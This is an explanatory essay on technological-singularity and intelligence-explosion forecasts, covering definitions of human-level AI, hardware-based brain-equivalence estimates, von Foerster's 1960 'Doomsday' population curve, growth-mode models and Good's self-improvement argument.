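# Singularity forecasts and the choice of human-level AI as a target

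## What the singularity and human-level AI mean

The technological singularity is a predicted point after which technology changes so fast that earlier models of the future no longer hold. Most people who predict one expect artificial intelligence to cause it. They expect machines to reach human-level intelligence, take over designing machines, and produce successors far more intelligent than people. Human-level AI is the stage at which machines match people across most mental tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the current term for roughly the same thing.

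Both ideas are about as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) reprints the passage in a timeline of early arguments. The statistician I. J. Good described runaway machine design in 1959 and named it an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" for such an event in a 1983 opinion article, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it with a book in 2005. Academics mostly avoided the subject. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) wrote that the discussion was taking place in internet forums, popular books and independent workshops, and suspected that universities had avoided it because it seemed speculative.

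That has changed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work at Google DeepMind, describes human-level AGI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that one of the main machine-learning conferences included a workshop on recursive self-improvement in its 2026 programme. The same survey describes a divided field, in which many researchers reject the idea of an intelligence explosion and remember how often AI has failed to deliver on large promises.

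### Three senses of "singularity"

The term "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function's value stops being finite. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. Writers about the future borrowed the term for several different ideas.

The oldest meaning of the singularity is accelerating change. In his 1958 memoir *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend and colleague, about the ever faster progress of technology. He wrote that the pace of change seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. That sentence is the only record of the conversation, and it is Ulam's paraphrase. It gives no date or cause and does not mention computers, although von Neumann had worked on them for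 years. Just before it, Ulam reports that von Neumann worried people might one day stop caring about science.

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, quoted Ulam's sentence and remarked that von Neumann seemed to have normal progress in mind. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the creation of minds greater than human, which would bring the future to a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reasoned that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can run a "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution does. A mind that ran those simulations much faster still would differ from us roughly as we differ from animals. This reasoning does not require a thinking computer. Vinge also listed other routes, including networks that "wake up", close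 links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain, and he thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely the easier route.

How much anyone can predict about events after the singularity is debatable. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted singularity ideas into three schools. He used a chess example to explain the strong claim that nobody can predict what a smarter-than-human mind would do. To know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will move, you must play at its level. But an amateur who cannot guess any of the moves can still predict who will win. Vinge himself, in the same paper, went on to discuss human extinction and the jobs that might remain for machines of only human ability. These objections are weaker against the more modest claim that detailed forecasts stop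 being very useful.

Good's intelligence explosion is a mechanism that could produce both the pace Ulam described and the horizon Vinge described. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine would design better machines, which would design better ones still. Chalmers took the intelligence explosion as the core sense of "singularity" and used the two terms interchangeably. In a later reply to commentators, Chalmers defined a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one.

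Yudkowsky argued that the three ideas support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. This contradicts the strong horizon view, which holds that nobody can predict that far ahead. It also contradicts the explosion view, because faster designers would disrupt the regular doubling. A smooth curve might show when machines will reach some threshold, but if Good was right, it is no guide to the years after that.

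"Singularity" now commonly refers to any very rapid take-off, and hardly anyone means a literal infinity. Genewein and colleagues point out that only hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with size, has a singularity in the mathematician's sense. On paper, such growth reaches infinity at a finite date. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anybody working in the field believes the real quantity will go to infinity. Some conceptual or practical limit would probably slow the growth first, though a hyperbola might still describe a long stretch of it.

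*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives the process. With the terms separated, one can accept one and doubt the next. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic, take an explosion seriously in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* But they allow that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, since experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time, in which case there would be an intelligence explosion without a singularity.

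### How much self-improvement counts

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do research that produces their more capable successors. Writers disagree about how much of the research the systems must do. Ord uses the term very broadly, including cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon stop. His examples go back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term for a system that fully autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and says "We are not there yet".

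"Intelligence explosion" is also loosely defined. Chan and colleagues use it to mean a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* defines it as exponential growth in capabilities, with each AI building the next one faster and better. Exponential growth alone seems too weak a criterion. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending on chips and more efficient algorithms, already grows about tenfold a year, which is exponential growth in the main input. Chan and colleagues contrast an explosion with the "rapid but largely steady" progress of recent years, so the sign to look for is a change of pace.

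### Human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence

Authors define "human-level" by comparison with different humans. Chalmers used "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as the average person. His AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and his AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Their artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts at virtually everything people do. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and a machine that reliably does better in perhaps a tenth of the time. Their standard is therefore something the size of a research field or a large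 corporation, whereas Chalmers measured superintelligence against one exceptional person. A machine that matched human experts in every subject but did not surpass them would fall between their AGI and their ASI, although they concede that it would arguably be a kind of superintelligence too.

All these scales treat intelligence as a single quantity by which people and machines can be ranked. Chalmers said he assumed this to keep the argument simple. Real systems have uneven abilities. Genewein and colleagues do not count AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superintelligences because each exceeds people in only one domain. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start, since current general-purpose models already outdo people in many respects while falling short in others. In practice, a machine becomes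 "human-level" when the weakest of its important skills match ours, and tests for AGI differ in which skills they treat as important.

### Why human-level AI became the trigger

Good's argument starts from a machine that is already better than any person. Vinge connected human-level AI to such a machine by claiming that if people can create human-equivalent machines at all, there is little doubt that they can construct more intelligent beings shortly afterwards. Chalmers divided the argument into three premises. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI at least equal to humans, the extension premise is that AI will soon lead to AI+, and the amplification premise is that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) combined these steps, describing an intelligence explosion as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far beyond humanity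 as a whole.

Human-level AI is supposed to matter because people design the machines, so a machine that matched its designers could do their job. Its owners could also copy it, memory included, and run it faster on better hardware. Chan and colleagues roughly estimated how large a workforce such copies could provide. They divided the amount of text that OpenAI's computers could generate in a day by the amount that a model produces on a research task of about one working day. The result is equivalent to between 2 million and 200 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's, which may be too optimistic. But it shows why matching human skill could be enough to start the process.

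The relevant skill is AI research, so the singularity and human-level AI again differ in part. Chan and colleagues think that companies may automate AI research before most other work because it is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, success would bring a large competitive advantage, and AI companies have unmatched data on how they do it themselves. A system could therefore set off an explosion while still being worse than people at many other tasks, such as handling physical objects. The median person cannot do frontier AI research, so a machine that met the DeepMind group's bar for AGI but had no special talent for research would not trigger an explosion by itself. General human equivalence thus seems neither necessary nor sufficient for the explosion, although forecasters have often used it as a stand-in for the trigger.

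Calling AI research "one skill" somewhat oversimplifies it, since the work includes writing code, choosing experiments, interpreting failures and managing the whole effort. Chan and colleagues count hard-to-automate tasks among the frictions that could slow the loop. They report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced people complete in hours or days. The range of skills also depends on where the improvements come from. If better software is enough, the machines need to be good at work done on computers. If progress also needs better chips, the loop includes work in factories and on construction sites, which requires many more abilities.

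### The dates

People have predicted dates for nearly every milestone these terms describe. Chalmers collected the predictions of Good, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil. Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave his predicted date a probability of more than 60%.

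| Forecaster | Year made | Event | Year predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 |
| Majority at the Thinking Machines workshop | 1992 | Hardware equal to the brain | 2002–2032 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity | By 2021 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | By 2030 |
| Chalmers | 2010 | Human-level AI | More likely than not before 2100 |
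| Muehlhauser and Salamon | 2012 | Human-level AI | Possibly by 2100 |
| Jack Clark | 2026 | AI that fully trains its successor | By the end of 2028 |
| Genewein and colleagues | 2026 | Human-level AGI | Perhaps by 2036 |
| Chan and colleagues | 2026 | AI that completes months-long AI research projects | By mid-2028 (tentative) |

The ten forecasts predict different events as well as different years, so no single test can settle them all. Each forecaster had some method, whether a fitted curve, an argument about feedback or plain judgement, and one can ask how it led to the date and how well the date has held up. Whether human-level AI is a sensible goal is a separate question. A forecast could correctly predict when engineers will reach it, even if they would have done better to build specialised systems or tools that help people with their work. Forecasts also have effects whether or not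 they come true. Chan and colleagues note that the leading companies, which aim to automate AI research, are investing more capital as a share of US output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. How far such predictions have influenced that investment, and what they have led governments and companies to do, are questions about people's decisions more than about the technology.

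## Forecasts made by extending growth curves

The simplest way to date the singularity is to fit a curve to the past growth of some quantity and extend it into the future. A hyperbola goes to infinity on a particular date, which the forecaster takes as the date of the singularity. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the forecaster has to choose a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, and calculate when the curve will cross it. Forecasters have mostly fitted hyperbolas to world population and economic output, and used thresholds mostly for computing power.

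### Why a hyperbola reaches infinity

A population that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, and however long this goes on, its size is always finite. The result is different if the growth rate itself rises with the size of the population. Suppose that a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. If N is the population and c is a constant, the growth rate is cN, and the number of people added per year is cN times N:

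dN/dt = cN^2

If dN/dt = cN^2, the rate of change of 1/N is −(1/N^2) × dN/dt, which equals −c. So 1/N falls by the same amount every year. For a population that starts at N0, 1/N reaches zero after 1/(cN0) years, at which point N is infinite.

The feedback can be weaker than this. If the growth rate is proportional to N^p, where p is any number above zero, N^(−p) falls in a straight line and the curve still reaches infinity at a finite date. A smaller p only makes the date later. When p is zero, growth is exponential.

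Scott Alexander's 2019 essay *1960*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex, gives an example with round numbers. A world of 100 million people in the year 1 takes 1,000 years to double, and every later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The population reaches 200 million around the year 1000, 400 million around 1500 and 800 million around 1750. The doubling times of 1,000, 500, 250 years and so on add up to 2,000 years, so the population would double infinitely many times by about the year 2000.

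### The population forecast for November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve of this sort to the human population in a *Science* article titled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth because animals compete for food and space. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply and then level off. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people differ because they can communicate and form coalitions. A large enough coalition would behave less like a crowd of competitors and more like a single player in a game against nature, so more people would mean better technology, better living conditions and faster growth.

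To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve that fitted them best:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is almost inversely proportional to the time left. In 1960 there were 66.87 years left. Raising that number to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion people. The real population was about 3.0 billion.

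| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Real population (billions) | Yearly growth the curve requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4% |

The formula fit two thousand years of historical data closely, with a typical error of about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his own time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. When they ran the formula backwards, it put the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They remarked that the assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back.

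The date has now passed, and researchers marked it with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026). Von Foerster and colleagues gave their date a margin of 5.5 years either way. But even if we move the date to 2032, the end of that margin, and keep the rest of the formula, it gives about 33 billion people today. The actual population is about 8.3 billion, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The margin measured how precisely the data fixed the date, assuming that growth stayed on the curve. It did not include the chance that growth would leave the curve, which was a much larger source of error.

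### How population left the curve

The formula's predictions held up well for about thirty years. Critics writing to *Science* had called it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", but the economist Javier Birchenall found in an October 2026 retrospective in the same journal that it consistently beat conventional projections. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes his finding that demographers repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. A bibliography kept by the systems scientist Umpleby lists two follow-ups in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987).

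By then the feedback had already failed. The annual growth rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, while the population itself fell below the curve only around 1993, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes. In the early 1960s the curve required growth of about 1.5% a year, and the real population was growing faster than that, so it built up a lead. Growth then slowed while the rate the curve required kept rising, but the lead took decades to disappear. Anyone who compared only the totals in 1987 would have thought the forecast was working, although the growth rate had been falling for two decades.

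The doubling times show the same break. By the dates in Popular Science, the population took about 127 years to go from one billion to two, 47 years to reach four, and another 48 to reach eight. If growth had stayed hyperbolic, the last doubling would have taken about half as long as the one before.

Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, tested the feedback by comparing the yearly growth rate with the size of the population from 1800 to 2023. Until 1949 a larger population went with faster growth, much as von Foerster and colleagues had assumed. The years from 1950 to 1961 were a transition, and since 1962 a larger population has gone with slower growth. The 1960 article therefore appeared just as the relationship it relied on was reversing, and Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, made a similar point to Popular Science.

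The economic demographer Dean Spears explained to the same magazine why the growth could not last. The population had grown because better food, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive, not because families were having many more of them, and death rates can fall only so far. Once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. Schooling, paid work for women, contraception and the move to cities also lowered birth rates. Spears added that population specialists already understood this in 1960. Bradshaw and colleagues found that the poorest regions with the highest birth rates entered the slowing phase later than richer ones, which fits this account.

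Birchenall offers a more general diagnosis. He thinks the mathematics was sound but that von Foerster mistook the conditions of his own period for permanent ones. Nautilus quotes an example in which an observer in 200 BCE, extending the trend since the start of farming, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. This somewhat undercuts the story about Charlemagne and Napoleon, because how well the forecast converges depends on which stretch of history the forecaster starts from.

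It is unclear how seriously von Foerster and colleagues meant the date. The date was von Foerster's birthday, and the article's subtitle made the forecast conditional on growth continuing as before. They ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate roughly in half. Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the article with von Foerster, objects to treating it as a failed prediction. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), he argues that the article was a tongue-in-cheek call for action, and that von Foerster expected societies to adapt in ways no one can predict from past data.

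SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) points out that the birth rate has fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level. This does not show that the warning worked. Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen even without the coercive programmes that China and India adopted in the 1970s, let alone without an article in *Science*. Rocha's defence of von Foerster himself seems fair, but the equation was wrong as a forecast, and textbooks cited it at face value for decades.

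Extending a line is still a common way to forecast population, and the newer lines also give different results. Bradshaw and colleagues extended the slowing phase until growth reached zero and projected a peak of 11.7 to 12.4 billion people between 2067 and 2076. The United Nations, which projects births and deaths separately, expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz (2026).

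### Hyperbolas and growth modes in the world economy

Economic output followed a similar path. For most of history people had more children whenever they had more food, so income per person stayed close to subsistence and total output grew about as fast as population. Alexander plotted how long the world economy took to double in different periods. The points formed a nearly straight line towards the early 21st century, and he wrote that a Roman or a Victorian with good data would have predicted roughly the same date. The doubling times stopped shrinking around 1960.

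Alexander's explanation, which he credits largely to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that new technology comes from people. More people made more discoveries, those discoveries made it possible to feed more people, and the cycle sped up. The cycle broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Machines made up for some of the missing workers, but they could not invent new technology. Alexander labels the essay very speculative and acknowledges complications, such as rich countries sending a growing share of their people into research while discoveries became harder to make.

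In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) fitted two million years of estimated world output with a series of exponential curves, one for each of three growth modes (hunting, farming and industry), rather than with a single hyperbola. Each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the previous one, and output rose a few hundredfold before the next took over. Hanson concluded that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, in which the economy would double in days. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) had suggested a transition within about 50 years to a doubling time between one month and four years.

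Growth of a few hundredfold takes eight or nine doublings. Hanson's 1998 note put the current doubling time at 15 years, so a mode of that length would last about 120 to 135 years. He thought the present mode was then about a century old, which would put the next transition around now. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only two earlier transitions, and the pattern does not show what would cause a third.

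If growth follows a hyperbola, it should speed up gradually, and people should see the singularity coming in the growth figures, whereas under Hanson's modes growth can stay steady for a century and then jump. The steady growth since 1960 counts against a simple hyperbola but is what Hanson's industrial mode would produce. In Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, treats it as undisputed that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than at any time before. He leaves open whether this came from continuous acceleration or from a new mode.

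Much of the ancient data is guesswork, since nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE. Better data might settle the matter. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* that figures for the centuries before 1500 are too unreliable to show a steady acceleration. Without those figures, the record is mostly one large speed-up around the Industrial Revolution, which a hyperbola and a change of mode can both fit.

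Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, built a more careful version of the hyperbola. He put randomness into growth itself, so each period in his model starts from wherever the last one ended. Shocks can therefore have lasting effects, as when a plague that kills a third of the population also reduces output in the following century. An ordinary fit treats each gap between the data and the curve as an isolated error. The model produces a spread of possible futures, which a reader commenting on the forum version summarized as a 50% chance of an infinite explosion before 2047. The model also gives even odds that world economic growth will exceed 30% a year by 2043, compared with about 3% now.

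Roodman took the model as evidence that the world economy may be less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, though he did not expect output to become infinite. He thought the economy could collapse, for example through environmental damage or an AI disaster, as well as grow explosively. Even with the added randomness, his 2047 date depends on a single growth law for all of history, so the model has to treat the steady decades since 1960 as a run of bad luck. If falling birth rates changed the law, the earlier millennia are a poor guide to the next twenty years.

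The economist William Nordhaus circulated *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* in 2015 and published it in 2021. He examined what else should be changing if computers were about to cause runaway growth, rather than extending total output. The expected changes depend on whether computing can replace other inputs. If it can, firms will buy more of it as it gets cheaper, capital will take a growing share of income, and productivity growth will speed up. Otherwise, the work that computers can't do will limit growth, however cheap they become. Nordhaus ran seven such tests on economic statistics, mostly American. Five were negative, and in the other two the trend was in the predicted direction but too slow to produce a singularity before about 2100.

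This is a better test than fitting a curve to total output because it checks the mechanism, and the population forecast failed when its mechanism did. But Nordhaus used data from before companies began selling large language models, so his tests can show that no singularity was under way in those years, not how easily later machines will replace people.

### Computing power and the brain

Moravec, Vinge, Bostrom and Kurzweil all based their forecasts on computer hardware, which has grown more smoothly than the economy. Their method also doesn't depend on growth becoming infinite. They estimated how much computing the human brain does, extended the trend in computing power, and found the year when it would reach that level.

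Moravec gave the clearest account of the first step. He started with the retina because engineers had already written programs that did part of its job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second in total. In his 1998 article *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec took the whole brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which put its requirement at 10^14 instructions a second. An ordinary computer of the time was approaching a billion. Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years at 18 months each, and Moravec expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s. His 1988 book *Mind Children* had used a lower figure for the brain, 10^13, and had predicted human equivalence by 2010 in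 a supercomputer and by 2030 in a personal computer.

The retina is an odd basis for an estimate of the whole brain, since thinking may need much more computing per gram than seeing. But because computing power doubles so often, even a large error in the estimate has a limited effect on the forecast date. If Moravec's figure was a hundred times too low, computers would need 6.6 more doublings, which would take only ten years at 18 months each. Vinge reported in 1993 that a minority at the Thinking Machines workshop suspected that single neurons do a great deal of computing on their own, in which case hardware might be ten orders of magnitude short. That would add about 33 doublings, or 50 years.

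These forecasts are also very sensitive to the doubling time. If computing power doubles every three years instead of every 18 months, the hundredfold error adds twenty years to the forecast and the ten orders of magnitude add a century. The method therefore depends less on neuroscience than on the assumption that engineers will keep up the pace.

Vinge's forecast used the hardware trend more loosely. He pointed to decades of steady progress in hardware and expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had already been making that claim for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. It did not happen before 2005, and 2030 is still a few years away. Vinge also wrote that he might be wrong, since the runaway would never start if hardware progress levelled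 off because nobody could automate the design of ever more complex chips.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) added a second estimate of the brain's computing power. It multiplies about 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, about 100 signals a second and perhaps five bits per signal, which gives around 10^17 operations a second. Bostrom used Moravec's 10^14 as the lower bound and his own estimate as the upper bound. He expected the fastest computers to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. Both predictions came true. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 in 2005, and its Summit passed 10^17 in 2018.

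For the software, Bostrom hoped that neuroscience would reveal how the brain learns, so that engineers could give a brain-like network plenty of experience and let it develop as an infant does. On this basis he argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the 21st century. In a later postscript he put the probability of this happening by 2033 below 50%.

Kurzweil turned the method into a general theory of progress, which he called the law of accelerating returns. He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 could buy across the 20th century, from electromechanical machines through vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. The curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so the doubling time was shrinking. When one technology reached its limits, another replaced it, and Kurzweil expected this to continue after silicon chips. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated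 that the brain performs 10^16 calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020. He allowed some years for the software and predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029.

Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is also a threshold, although readers often take it for the point where a curve goes to infinity. He estimated that $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second by then. If the world spent a trillion dollars on computing that year, it would buy 10^35 calculations a second. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 each come to 10^26, so the machines built that year would have a billion times the computing power of all humanity. Kurzweil judged that this would transform human life profoundly. He could as easily have chosen a million times, which would have given an earlier date. The forecast also depends on the doubling time continuing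 to shrink. Going from 10^16 to 10^26 in 25 years means doubling every nine months. At 18 months per doubling, computers would cross his threshold around 2070.

Computing hardware has improved more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. In 2020 a graphics card that cost $700 did about 3 × 10^13 standard operations a second, so $1,000 bought a few hundred times less computing power than he had forecast, although counting less precise operations would narrow the gap. He repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and neither has passed. If a machine meets his standard by 2029, it will have done so without the cheap hardware he argued it needed. Auditors have given his other predictions mixed marks.

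### Why enough hardware was not enough

The main lesson from these forecasts is that predicting hardware well was not enough to predict AI well. Supercomputers passed Moravec's 1988 figure for the brain in the early 2000s, well before his 2010 date, but nobody had a program that could make them think. His forecast of cheap hardware was also close. By 2022 a $1,600 graphics card did about 8 × 10^13 operations a second, just under his second estimate. A machine that does as many operations a second as a brain still needs the right program, and the retina calculation can't be used to predict when someone will find one.

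Moravec answered that AI researchers had made slow progress for decades because they were working on computers with roughly the power of an insect's nervous system, and that software would improve once they had better machines. This now looks at least partly right. The general-purpose language models of the 2020s came from training large neural networks on enormous amounts of hardware, and they arrived in about the decade when he expected cheap human-equivalent computers. This timing does not prove that matching the brain's computing power was the relevant threshold, because training a model takes far more computing than running it.

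Training a neural network uses computing power to search for software, and Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, based her 2020 forecast on how much computing that search would take. She estimated this using several comparisons with biology, or "biological anchors". The smallest is one human lifetime. A brain that does 10^15 operations a second performs 10^24 operations in a billion seconds, or about 32 years, before any allowance for the inefficiency of machine learning. The largest is all of evolution, which she estimated took about 10^41 operations across all the nervous systems that ever lived. She gave most of the weight to anchors in between, for which she started with a network about as powerful as a brain and estimated how much data it would need.

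Cotra then asked when somebody could afford the training run. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two or three years, that hardware would get cheaper, and that companies would spend more, up to about 1% of US output. She defined "transformative" AI as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does today, and estimated the probability of it arriving at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) cites these figures in a report on economic growth.

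The anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so the median depends heavily on how much weight each one gets. Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, calling biological comparisons "the trick that never works". He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that we can infer very little about how much one needs from how much the other needs, and that Moravec had already made the same mistake. A new algorithm could make all the anchors irrelevant. Defenders of the report answered that it was most useful for setting rough bounds, and that a forecaster who rejects the anchors still needs some other basis for a date.

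Cotra has since moved her dates much closer. In August 2022 she put her median at 2040. Her reasons included faster progress in deep learning than she had expected, and that kinds of training that need less compute now looked sufficient. She had also lowered the bar, since AI good enough to automate AI research might produce the remaining advances. In a published discussion in November 2023 she gave a median of about 13 years for AI that could do nearly all remote jobs, which is a somewhat different event. Her median had been thirty years away in 2020 and eighteen in 2022, so her record does not fit Platt's complaint that AI is always thirty years off, and the 2020 forecast now looks too slow. Other forecasters have turned to direct measurements of what models can do, such as time horizons, which need no estimate of the brain.

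### Whether AI could restart the feedback

The population and output hyperbolas failed because richer societies stopped producing proportionally more people, and therefore proportionally more inventors. Alexander's essay ends with the possibility that AI might remove that obstacle. In the old loop, more money meant more food, then more people, then more research. If AI systems can do research, money can buy computers to do it, without the twenty-year wait for a child to grow up. The AI would not need to be much more intelligent than people, as long as spending more on it kept producing more research. Alexander expected some other bottleneck to stop the process eventually, though perhaps only after things had become very strange.

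In the Coefficient Giving report, Tom Davidson set out the economist's version of the argument, which treats AI as capital. In standard growth models, each added machine raises output by less if the number of workers stays the same. That limit weakens when machines can do the workers' jobs. More capital then produces more output, which pays for more capital. Most of the models Davidson examined predict explosive growth, which he defined as more than 30% a year. He also thought people who distrust all such models should give explosive growth some probability, because growth has sped up greatly over the long run and nobody fully understands why.

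*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Washington think tank Foundation for American Innovation, objects that these results follow almost trivially from one assumption about returns. Suppose AI has replaced labour completely, so that output depends only on capital K and is proportional to K^α. If α is above 1, doubling the capital more than doubles output, and the economy reaches infinity at a finite date, for the same reason as the population in von Foerster's model. If α is slightly below 1, diminishing returns slow growth down. The objection is a good reason to distrust any precise date from these models. But it does not show that an explosion is unlikely, because only steady exponential growth requires an exact value of α, namely 1. Whether growth would explode depends on which side of 1 α would fall, which the formula does not determine.

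The forecast also depends on whether AI replaces researchers or only helps them. A reader of Alexander's essay who worked on energy storage commented that AI would make researchers more productive long before it did research by itself. Alexander agreed but doubted that this would be enough to create the loop that leads to a hyperbola. If one AI tool doubles a scientist's output, buying a second tool will not triple it. The speed of progress would still depend on the number of scientists, and people would get a large one-off gain.

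Birchenall has urged the same caution about AI in light of the population forecast. *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione*, in the Italian newspaper Alto Adige, reports his view that current AI progress can be real and significant without putting us on an inevitable path to ever-faster growth. Believers in explosive growth can accept this because their case no longer rests on a fitted curve, but without the curve they also lose its date. If the old feedback stopped around 1960 and only AI can restart it, we cannot predict when that will happen from two thousand years of population figures or from Roodman's date of 2047. The date depends on when AI can do research without people, and on whether each improvement then makes the next one easier or harder to find.

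## The self-improvement argument and its equations

According to the self-improvement argument, machines that design better machines would cause the singularity. Predicting a date from this argument requires estimates of how long each generation takes to build the next and how much better the next one is. A fitted curve can give a date without any account of the cause.

### Good's argument

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good told the argument as a story. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, and only the last million involved human beings, so the remaining steps looked easy. With many times the money, engineers could get from the lizard to the baby, and with slightly more they could get to a baby Newton. They would then educate the machine,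 teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to then enter an "explosive" development, meaning one far faster than ever before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) condensed the story into the argument people now quote, that a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still. This time he gave no single year, but thought it more probable than not that people would build the machine within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without such a machine, although he correctly expected that engineers would rely on large artificial neural networks.

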